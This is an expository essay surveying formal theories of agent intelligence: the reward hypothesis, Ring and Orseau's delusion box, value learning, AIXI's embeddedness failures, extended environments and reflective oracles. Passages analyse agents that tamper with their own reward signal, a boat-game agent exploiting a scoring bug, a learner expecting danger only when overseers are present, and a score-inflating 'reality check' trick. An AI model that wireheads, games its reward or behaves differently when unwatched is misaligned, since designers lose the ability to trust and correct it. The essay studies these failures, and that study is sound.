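A preference for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a commuter wants to ride one way and walk the other, in either order. Walking back must then get a higher reward than riding back if the commuter rode to work, and a lower one if they walked. A reward that depends only on the current step can't do this, because it gives each way of returning a fixed value. Legg and Hutter's environments can, because their rewards can depend on the whole history. For a task of fixed length, such an environment can give the utility of the whole history as a reward at the end.

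Completeness is also a problem. Bowling and colleagues cite the view that virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable. Suppose a judge's goal is to be both just and merciful, and in one case she prefers neither the full sentence nor a pardon. She doesn't consider them equally good either. If she did, a small improvement to the pardon, such as a written apology from the offender, would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. A numerical utility u can't represent this, because u(sentence) must be greater than, less than or equal to u(pardon). Whoever writes a reward function for a robot judge therefore has to decide how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth, even if no human judge has ever decided this.

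*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that completeness also fails for adaptive agents such as living things. Grass and grasshoppers succeed in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. Their aim is to persist, which is a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, and the paper concludes that no reward can represent it. This doesn't follow, because completeness requires a single goal to rank outcomes and doesn't require ranking grass against grasshoppers. A reward of 1 for persisting and 0 for failing represents a pass-or-fail aim quite well.

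Independence excludes some ordinary engineering goals. Suppose a self-driving taxi should be as fast as possible, provided that it uses no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. It has three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 12 |
| C | 40 | 8 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. A coin toss between A and C averages 35 minutes and 9 units, while a coin toss between B and C averages 30 minutes and 10 units. Both tosses stay within the limit and the second is faster, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a goal with a limit on an average can violate independence.

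A stream of rewards also doesn't determine what an agent should do with it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates the syntax of a goal, which includes what a reward can express, from its semantics, the assumptions that connect rewards with the preferences they stand for. An agent that had to keep its total reward within a certain range would act quite differently on the same numbers from one that had to maximise it. The reward channel carries only the numbers, so the instruction to maximise them has to be in the agent already.

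### Learning that never finishes

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that shape their field. They ask researchers to recognise which goals the five axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing a goal, such as constraints or logical conditions, but not to abandon the hypothesis. They would drop the other two assumptions, which are the habit of modelling environments in detail without a standard model of an agent and the view that learning means finding a solution and then stopping.

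A program that learns backgammon plays a vast number of games until, ideally, it plays perfectly and has nothing left to learn. Researchers often choose problems with an end point like this because the usual mathematical model of an environment guarantees that a best policy exists. Abel and colleagues would rather study agents that keep adapting, but they leave open how to measure the progress of an agent that has no solution to reach.

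Universal intelligence doesn't require an agent to stop learning, and AIXI updates its beliefs for as long as it runs. Whether it always has more to learn depends on the environment. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) points out that a changing environment doesn't necessarily keep an agent learning. If an environment rotates through four tasks, an agent can master all four and then only has to recognise which one it faces. An agent needs to learn endlessly only in environments that keep presenting new problems. Legg and Hutter's definition includes such environments, since a short program can generate an endless series of different tasks, but gives them no special weight.

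### The delusion box

Even if a reward function expresses a goal perfectly, an agent that maximises reward may not pursue the goal, because it receives a number rather than the situation the number describes. Suppose an app counts the minutes a newcomer saves on her way to work, and she discovers that she can edit the count. If she only wants a high count, she can get one much faster by editing it than by learning the tram routes.

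In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model an agent that can alter its own observations. Observations from an inner environment pass through a "delusion box" before they reach the agent, and part of each action is a program the box runs to alter them. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. They consider four agents, all based on AIXI, which differ in their utility functions and in how much weight they give the future.

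The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which is part of what it observes, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can do this without being certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

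P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.6 per step, this happens by the time P passes about 71%.

The goal-seeking agent needs its observations to match a certain pattern only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If matching the pattern without the box takes five steps and the shortest matching sequence of observations takes two, faking that sequence with the box is worth eight times as much. The agent will do so as soon as it assigns the box a probability above 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent aims to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce a sequence regular enough to predict without error.

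Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. It seeks observations that rule out as many environments as possible, and a sequence it wrote itself gives it no information about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently. They argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to act similarly. They call their results statements and arguments, not theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments for the other three agents aren't complete proofs. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box.

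By the standard of universal intelligence, this behavior is not a failure. The inner environment and the box together form one environment with a fixed law, and an agent that sets its own reward to the maximum earns the most there, more than an agent that ignores the box and does the intended task. The behavior is cheating only if judged by a goal that the designer had in mind but left out of the equation.

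The agent couldn't have learned the designer's goal from earlier experience either. Before the newcomer learns how to edit the count, "short journeys bring reward" and "a high count brings reward" predict the same rewards, and after she edits it, only the second is true.

One remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. Such an agent estimates from its observations how long its journeys really take, and editing the count doesn't shorten them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* considers this the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The paper accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one can fail in simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.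 This is a fair reply, but the designer still has to specify which features of the model matter, and this brings back the built-in goal that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Designers can also write a reward function that doesn't match what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent in the boat game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Designers could instead let a machine infer the reward function from how people behave. The machine would then learn from actions instead of rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that actions alone are compatible with any goal.

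They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose a newcomer takes tram 4 every morning although tram 7 is faster. Each of these pairs fits:

| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| A quick journey | Sensibly, except that she overlooks tram 7 |
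| A slow journey | Against her own wishes, with the same oversight |
| Tram 4 for its own sake | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She takes tram 4 whatever she wants |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because we can extend each row to fit whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Occam's razor would tell the observer to choose the simplest pair. But every pair that fits contains a full description of her behaviour, since a short program can apply p to R and print the result. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last two rows are almost that simple, because each is little more than a record of what she does. If her behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe, they might take 10,050. The pair in the first row also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious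 they are. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make it longer, noting that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. They call this step a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair.

The second row doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning the first row into the second takes only a few bits in any reasonable programming language, since it means reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. Simplicity therefore gives the observer almost no reason to think that she wants a quick journey rather than a slow one, and a robot that guessed wrong would help her arrive late. Like every result about K, this assumes that the language wasn't designed to favor a particular answer.

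Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result with another of Hume's arguments, that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Yet people often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" they didn't learn from observation. Experience may still have contributed, because someone who has waited for a tram in the rain knows that she dislikes it. But she needs a further assumption to conclude that the man beside her dislikes it too, and his behaviour alone can't supply it.

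### Priors over goals

Value learning accepts that an agent needs assumptions about goals and puts them in a prior. LessWrong's *value learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed an agent comparable to AIXI that has a pool of possible utility functions instead of one. Each function U has a probability that depends on the agent's interactions so far. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

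Σ P(U | history) · U

where the sum runs over the pool.

Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want parcels moved quickly or quietly. It then sees her carry one slowly and quietly. If it assumes that people act on their wishes 90% of the time, the probability that she wants quiet rises to 90%. If it instead assumes that people act against their wishes 90% of the time, the same observation lowers the probability to 10%. The robot can learn about its goal from experience only because its designer has decided how people's actions relate to their wishes.

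*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies value learning to the reward signal. An unknown true utility function assigns an inner reward to each state of the world, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may have been distorted. If the newcomer's app always shows the maximum, the reading carries no information about how well she is doing. An agent that uses rewards as evidence of what is valuable has no reason to tamper with its reward signal in this way, provided it knows that the result would be uninformative. Its designer has to give it that knowledge, or a prior from which it can learn it.

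The most recent extension of AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lets the user choose the goal by replacing the total reward with any continuous utility function of the history. The environment therefore needn't send rewards. Safety is part of the motive, because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as closely as we like. Without it, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for taking a certain action for the first time at step t. It should take the action at some point, but it always gains by waiting one more step.

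With a more general utility function, we also have to decide how to interpret the programs in AIXI's prior that stop making predictions. We can treat the stop as a chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next. Suppose that action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a one-half chance at each step of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If the end means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent cautiously assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 here, action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the death interpretation, which is the usual one. The agent couldn't confirm it by experience, because a dead agent receives no percepts.

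Their utility functions still depend only on actions and observations, so they don't solve the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had such a utility function. A user could write one that penalises tampering, since the history records the agent's actions, but she would have to know in advance which actions count as tampering.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also generate its own goals. Sigaud and colleagues classify open-ended learners by where their goals come from. Extrinsic agents get their goals from outside, autotelic agents generate all their own, and teachable agents generate goals that other people can influence through demonstrations, instructions or feedback. The policy and the reward function, R(history, g), both take the current goal g as an input, so the same trip to the river can count as a failure if the goal was to reach the office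 and a success if the goal was to reach the river.

Autotelic agents usually choose goals based on things they have already managed to do, and they learn fastest from tasks at the limit of their abilities. A newcomer who gets off at the wrong stop and finds a market may decide to go back the next week, and later to get there before it opens. Built-in drives, which psychologists call intrinsic motivations, guide such choices by favouring novelty, better predictions or growing competence. These agents therefore begin with values, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas's theory requires agents to begin without any. If a delusion box is available, an agent that only wants its predictions to come true will use it, while one that wants to learn about the world has a reason not to.

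The newcomer can't be mistaken about a goal she sets herself in the way a robot can about its owner's, but self-set goals make an agent harder to evaluate. An agent that sets out to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 produces new goals forever and achieves every one. It satisfies Sigaud and colleagues' basic definition, which calls a process open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something that observer considers new. They find such cases trivial and suggest that observers could demand more interesting novelty, or that agents should generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals. Either way, somebody has to judge what is interesting. An evaluator can't compare two autotelic agents by how often each achieves its own goals, since one may have chosen easier ones. She has to give both the same goals, which makes them extrinsic agents during the test.

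## Agents that are part of their environment

Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent alter what it observes, but nothing in that environment can alter the agent's program. A real robot's program, by contrast, runs on a computer that can overheat or lose power, and the robot's owner can change the code. Researchers call an agent embedded if the environment it acts in also runs its program and can alter it. Legg and Hutter's definition does not cover embedded agents because it treats the policy π and the environment μ as separate, and so does AIXI.

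### Why AIXI can't model itself

AIXI's hypotheses are the computable environments. A program that described a world containing AIXI would have to compute what AIXI does next, and no program can do this because AIXI is uncomputable. The world that AIXI actually occupies is therefore not among its hypotheses.

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, has the same problem. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per round. As Bensinger explains in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), AIXItl itself far exceeds this limit, since it takes roughly t · 2^l steps per round. If l is 20, that is about a million times more than any program it considers, so none of its hypotheses can include a copy of it.

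AIXI's actions are another obstacle, because its prior gives a probability for each percept given the actions so far, but no probabilities for the actions themselves. The actions are free inputs that AIXI chooses from outside the model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this position with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because his brain isn't in the game. AIXI also plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step, since nothing in its model could damage the process that chooses its actions.

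### The anvil

*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens", because neither can represent the possibility that an outside event could change its own computations.

A small calculation shows what depends on this. A robot earns 0.5 per round by working and has 100 rounds left, so work is worth 50. It also gives a small probability p to the idea that dropping an anvil on its own computer will bring a reward of 1 in every round. If it knows that the anvil would otherwise end its rewards, dropping it is worth 100p, and the robot will do so only if p is above one half. If it assumes that otherwise life would go on as before, dropping the anvil is worth

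100p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 50p

This is more than 50 however small p is, so a chance of one in a million is enough.

AIXI falls between these two robots. Its hypotheses include environments in which every reward is zero once the anvil has fallen, which amounts to death for an agent whose only goal is reward. But AIXI can't infer such an environment from the fact that its decisions come from the computer under the anvil. It also experiments only when it expects to gain reward, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that it may explore too little. The argument therefore establishes that AIXI has no built-in reason to protect its computer, which is less than Yudkowsky claimed.

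Bensinger presents the dispute as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests fitting the robot with a scanner that reads its own transistors, so it can learn how its hardware relates to its behaviour. Trainers could also punish it a little whenever it approached something dangerous. Bensinger answers that the robot would learn only what its trainers consider dangerous, which leaves out dangers they haven't thought of. It might also decide that a large reward at the foot of a cliff was worth a few small punishments. It would also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so it would expect the cliff edge to be harmless when nobody is there.

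The last two difficulties apply to any agent that learns from punishments, embedded or not. Bensinger's comparison with people is a better argument. Someone who sees others die or suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes herself. AIXI can watch other computers get crushed and predict perfectly what they will do afterwards, but it has no way to count itself among them. A reader commented under the essay that his children would have made the anvil mistake long ago if their parents hadn't watched them, which is a fair point, but children grow out of it.

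*Anvil Problem* mentions a possible repair: redefining what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. For example, a magnet held near the robot's processor might make the robot turn right when the best move was left. Ordinary AIXI finds "right" in its record, treats it as its own free choice and learns nothing about magnets. The revised version recomputes what it would have chosen, gets "left", and sees through its camera that the robot turned right. The simplest explanation is that magnets interfere with its movements, from which it can infer that an anvil would interfere with them permanently. It still doesn't believe that its choices come from the processor, but it can learn to protect the processor if someone first shows it non-fatal damage.

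### Moving the agent into the environment

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) change the definition of intelligence instead of repairing AIXI. They begin by combining Legg's measure with Stuart Russell's idea of comparing only the programs that a given computer can run. Each program gets a fixed number of computing steps per round and a fixed amount of memory. It may rewrite itself, so in each round it produces an action and the program it will use next.

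They then put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will be. It might accept the proposal, install an update from the owner or wipe the memory. Actions and observations no longer need a separate channel, since the environment can read whatever the agent has written and write its response in the same place. At this stage, a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code.

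An environment that can read the agent's program can also treat agents differently based on that program. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is now an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The city whose police read minds, which the observer-independence assumption excluded, is therefore allowed.

In the last step, the environment also runs the agent's program. The agent can't have more computing power than the environment provides, so the limit on steps per round is no longer needed. Hutter modeled the agent and the environment as two machines, each with a private work tape. Orseau and Ring use a single machine, and the agent is the content of one of its tapes, which the machine uses like any other.

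One limit remains. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, so Orseau and Ring allow at most l bits for the program with which the agent starts. Their final definition of the best program is

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here π₁ is the program the designers write, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by step t. The environment's law, ρ (rho), gives the probability of each possible πₜ, and the sum runs over all of them. The utility function u rates how good things are from 0 to 1, and γₜ (gamma) is the weight of step t. The V on the right adds the value of all later steps, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest total.

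Orseau and Ring's example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards, and moving patterns called gliders may destroy it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that only the next two steps count, with a weight of 1/2 each. A program that does nothing has an even chance of losing its heart at each step, so its value is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375. Another program builds a wall, which goes up in time with probability 0.8 and then keeps out every glider. Its value is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.8, so it is the better program.

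### What is left of the division

The equation contains no actions, observations or rewards from outside. Nothing but the initial program separates the agent from the rest of the world, and only at the first moment. Orseau and Ring say that this boundary may blur or disappear as soon as the two interact, and that πₜ is then just a window onto the part of the world that the utility function uses. That window can cover the entire grid, as when u counts all the live cells. A program that destroys itself at once but fills the grid with live cells then gets an excellent score, even though no agent remains that could be intelligent.

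This drops only half of the observer-independence assumption. The environment no longer responds in the same way to all agents with the same history, but ρ is still a fixed law that is the same whoever describes it.

The designers also have to supply ρ and u. They don't know the true law of the universe, so Orseau and Ring recommend a universal prior adjusted by everything the designers do know. Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ, and the adjustment doesn't settle which reference machine to use. The utility function u also comes from outside the agent. It determines which program is best, but the program need not contain it in any form, just as a moth has no representation of reproductive success.

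Experience matters less in this definition than in AIXI. If the designers knew exactly what would happen and had enough bits, they could write every correct response into the first program, and it would never need to learn. Learning helps only because ρ is uncertain and l is limited. The definition measures how good a program is for a particular world as its designers understand it, regardless of how much of the program's knowledge comes from experience.

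According to *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares considered the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. They also found that an agent that sees its future versions as ordinary parts of the world can run into problems when it reasons about them. In a simple approach based on formal logic, it may put off an important task forever because each day it concludes that tomorrow's version will do it.

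Orseau and Ring avoid such puzzles by scoring programs from outside. The best program is the one with the highest value, and it handles self-reference as far as doing so raises that value. This works as a definition, but it doesn't show a designer how to write the program.

### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) takes a smaller step that makes experiments possible. Its extended environments can read the agent but not alter it. An ordinary environment produces the next percept from the history alone, μ(history), while an extended environment also takes the agent as an input, μ(π, history). It can therefore run a copy of the agent and base the reward on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The paper adapts Υ by adding up an agent's rewards over all computable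 extended environments in which total reward is bounded, again giving more weight to simple ones. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues suggest that this would measure self-reflection, because an agent that never considers its own hypothetical behaviour would find many of these rewards unpredictable.

One of their environments is called Tempting Button. On each turn the agent enters a room, which contains a button with probability 25%.

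- If there is a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it.
- If there is no button, nothing the agent does matters. The environment runs a copy of the agent with the same history, except that the copy sees a button in this room. If the copy pushes it, the real agent gets −1, and otherwise it gets +1.

Pushing a button always earns more on that turn than leaving it alone, and has no later consequences. But an agent disposed to push loses a point in every room without a button, and most rooms have none. Always pushing therefore averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, while never pushing averages +0.5.

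Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning agents for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds. The Q-learner keeps a table of how good each action has been, DQN replaces the table with a neural network, and A2C and PPO adjust their policies directly. An agent that would push a fraction x of buttons, real or hypothetical, scores 0.5 − x on average, so we can also use each agent's score to estimate how often it pushed.

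| Agent | Average reward per turn | Estimated share of buttons pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four agents did worse than one that decides by coin toss whether to push each button, which would average 0. They did badly because they learned from experience in the usual way. Whenever they met a button, pushing it was rewarded and not pushing it lost them a point.

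An agent in this environment could discover the connection without introspection, although Alexander and colleagues say it seems to have no way of doing so. It could refuse every button for 1,000 turns, push every button for the next 1,000 and compare its averages, which would be about +0.5 and −0.5. It would learn from ordinary experience that refusing is better, without asking what it would do in a room it wasn't in. The results count against agents that learn the value of each action separately, not against learning from experience in general.

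In another of their environments, learning can't help the agent. The environment gives a single reward at the start, which depends on how the agent would respond to a history containing an action it would never take. Two agents can therefore behave identically in every situation they could reach, yet only one gets the reward. Legg and Hutter's definition always gives two such agents the same score.

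This sensitivity to impossible situations also makes the score easy to raise. Alexander and colleagues describe a change they call the reality check. The modified agent looks through its history, and if it finds an action that it would not have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. Only simulated copies ever find such an action, so in real life the modified agent behaves exactly like the original.

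They tried the reality check in an environment that rewards an agent for acting as it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. A copy given such a false history soon finds an action in it that it wouldn't have taken, and freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the agent for repeating its first action, which is easy to learn. They combined this environment, and another that rewards an agent for acting as if it learned half as fast, with the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The reality check significantly improved the scores of both DQN and PPO over 10,000 episodes. The modified agents did better because their copies had become predictable, not because they had become better at modelling themselves in any useful sense. A high average score over extended environments may therefore show that an agent is simple to simulate rather than that it reflects on itself.

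Newcomb's paradox, a famous puzzle in decision theory, has the same form as these examples. A predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. Alexander and colleagues note that once we write the puzzle as an extended environment, the best policy is clearly to take only the closed box, because its contents depend on the player's policy.

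### Which failures have proofs

The obvious way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions as well as its percepts, by applying Solomonoff's method to the whole history. Researchers assumed for years that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent joint AIXI and note that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

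They test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each percept repeats the agent's latest action. AIXI soon learns this, but joint AIXI may not, because it also weights its hypotheses by how well they predicted the actions. Two hypotheses illustrate the problem. The first predicts that every percept will copy the action, but assigns each action a probability of 1/2. The second predicts the actions perfectly, but predicts the percepts no better than chance.

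AIXI ignores how well they predict actions. In each round the second hypothesis loses half its weight and the first loses nothing, so after ten rounds the odds are 1,024 to 1 for copying. In joint AIXI each hypothesis loses half its weight in every round, the first for its guess about the action and the second for its guess about the percept. If they start out equal, they stay equal. When the agent has just acted, the second is temporarily ahead by 2 to 1, and the probability that the percept will copy the action is

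⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔

It is still two thirds after a million rounds of perfect copying.

This wouldn't last with the full set of programs. If one program can predict the actions, another can predict and copy them, and it would soon overtake both. Failure therefore requires a series of actions that no program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a theorem about sequence prediction to prove that such a series exists and that, with these actions, joint AIXI never settles on the copying rule. Their proof confirms the suspicion that treating actions like percepts can destroy AIXI's guarantee of learning.

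Wyeth and Hutter note that an adversary chose the actions in the proof. A real joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce such a series, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They also don't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil. The failure also depends on a technical detail. Some of Solomonoff's programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the problem is open, and they can't guarantee that the learning is fast.

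Other variants change the set of hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed Reflective AIXI, which gives both the agent and the environments access to a reflective oracle. This idealised device answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that use the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. The agent is then no harder to compute than its environments, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they studied and should be more widely appreciated. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

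*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment and learns to predict both. Its beliefs about the two are independent, so what it learns about itself tells it nothing about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its agents consider "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together, and this matters most when the environment contains similar agents. AIXI's inability to represent itself therefore comes from how it was originally constructed, and other agents with a universal prior need not share it.

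Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's final model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Their complaint is reasonable, since an equation that applies to any pattern of bits in any world, under any utility function, explains little about what makes some patterns intelligent.

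### Is the separate agent a harmless idealisation?

A defender of the separate agent can argue that every model leaves something out and that this omission rarely matters. Many people have believed that their minds were distinct from their bodies and have still managed daily life well enough. The defence works for chess, because no move on the board can affect the computer that chose it. Even Orseau and Ring grant that their framework may be a step backwards for systems with a narrow task, because it obscures the exchange of actions and observations that we want to study.

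The traditional formalism can also describe more damage to an agent than its critics suggest. If an anvil crushes the robot, we can say that its policy π is unchanged and that the environment μ has stopped responding to its actions, which gives the same rewards. Improvements are harder to describe this way. If the owner installs a faster processor and the robot then solves problems it could not solve before, we have to say that π is unchanged and that μ now corrects the robot's actions before they take effect. This also gives the right total reward, but it attributes the robot's new ability to its surroundings.

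The formalism cannot represent a reward that depends on the agent other than through its actions. In Tempting Button, two agents with identical histories get different rewards because of what they would do elsewhere. A robot whose thinking drains the battery that also powers its arms raises a similar problem, since two robots that make the same movements may run out of power at different times. A chess rating can reasonably ignore such cases, but Legg and Hutter set out to measure success in a wide range of environments. Their separation of agent from environment excludes every environment where rewards depend directly on the agent's program or on the resources its thinking uses.

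## Environments that contain other learning agents

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that the standard definition, which treats the agent as separate from its environment, excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, because the responses of such agents "cannot be determined or inferred in advance" without some knowledge of their goals. This claim is too strong as stated. A player in the Two Coins Game can't determine in advance how the coins will land either, but she can learn their bias by watching them. If a program can describe how an opponent behaves, the opponent is part of a computable environment, and Legg and Hutter's definition already covers it.

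In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins the round if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna shows heads, she wins exactly when Ben shows heads, so her environment is

μ(win | history, heads) = π_Ben(heads | history)

where π_Ben is Ben's policy. Ben may learn, bluff or hold grudges, but one fixed policy covers all of this, as it did for the newcomer who learned the tram routes.

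Two learners can still do badly against each other. Suppose each treats the other as a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. Anna, who wins when the two sides match, shows the side that Ben has shown more often. Ben shows the opposite of the side that Anna has shown more often. When the count is tied, they show heads. Anna then wins the first round, Ben the next two, Anna the next three, Ben the next four, and so on. The losing streaks keep getting longer, although the loser could end any of them by noticing that the winner keeps showing the same side. Neither notices, because neither considers that the other might be reacting to anything.

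### A grain of truth

The usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner will come to predict well requires its prior to give some weight to the environment it actually faces. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if all the players in an infinitely repeated game meet this condition and act as well as possible given their beliefs, their play eventually comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

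It is hard to find a set of policies that contains the best replies of players who consider every policy in the set possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs we use here, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. Both players expected a policy of this kind, so each has a grain of truth about the other.

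If the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set of policies they consider. We could add that reply, but as Meulemans and colleagues explain, this changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, which we would then have to add as well. Including every possible policy doesn't solve the problem, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give positive weight to each.

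AIXI can't represent a second AIXI, just as it can't represent itself. Two AIXIs playing matching pennies are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other, though this doesn't prove that they would fail. The objection that the definition excludes intelligent opponents is correct in this case, because AIXI is uncomputable and Υ covers only computable environments.

The problem can arise even if every opponent we will ever build is computable. Anna and Ben were both computable, and simple enough to play with pencil and paper, but each failed because the other was more complicated than anything they had considered. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

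### Reflective oracles

Anna could try to predict Ben by running his program. But if his program predicts Anna by running hers, the two programs keep running each other and neither reaches a decision. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces this simulation with questions to a reflective oracle, the idealised device behind Reflective AIXI.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability above p?", even if T itself consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Its answer is also not fully determined if T might run forever without producing an output.

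This freedom prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. The tram company that cancelled any tram a predictor expected behaved like this program. If the company consulted a reflective oracle about its timetable, a tram would run with probability one half, and the oracle's answer would not be wrong.

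Anna now asks the oracle whether Ben will show heads with a probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Ben asks the same about Anna and does the reverse. If Ben were more likely to show heads, Anna would certainly show heads, so Ben would certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. Supposing that he is more likely to show tails also leads to a contradiction. So both must show heads with probability one half, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

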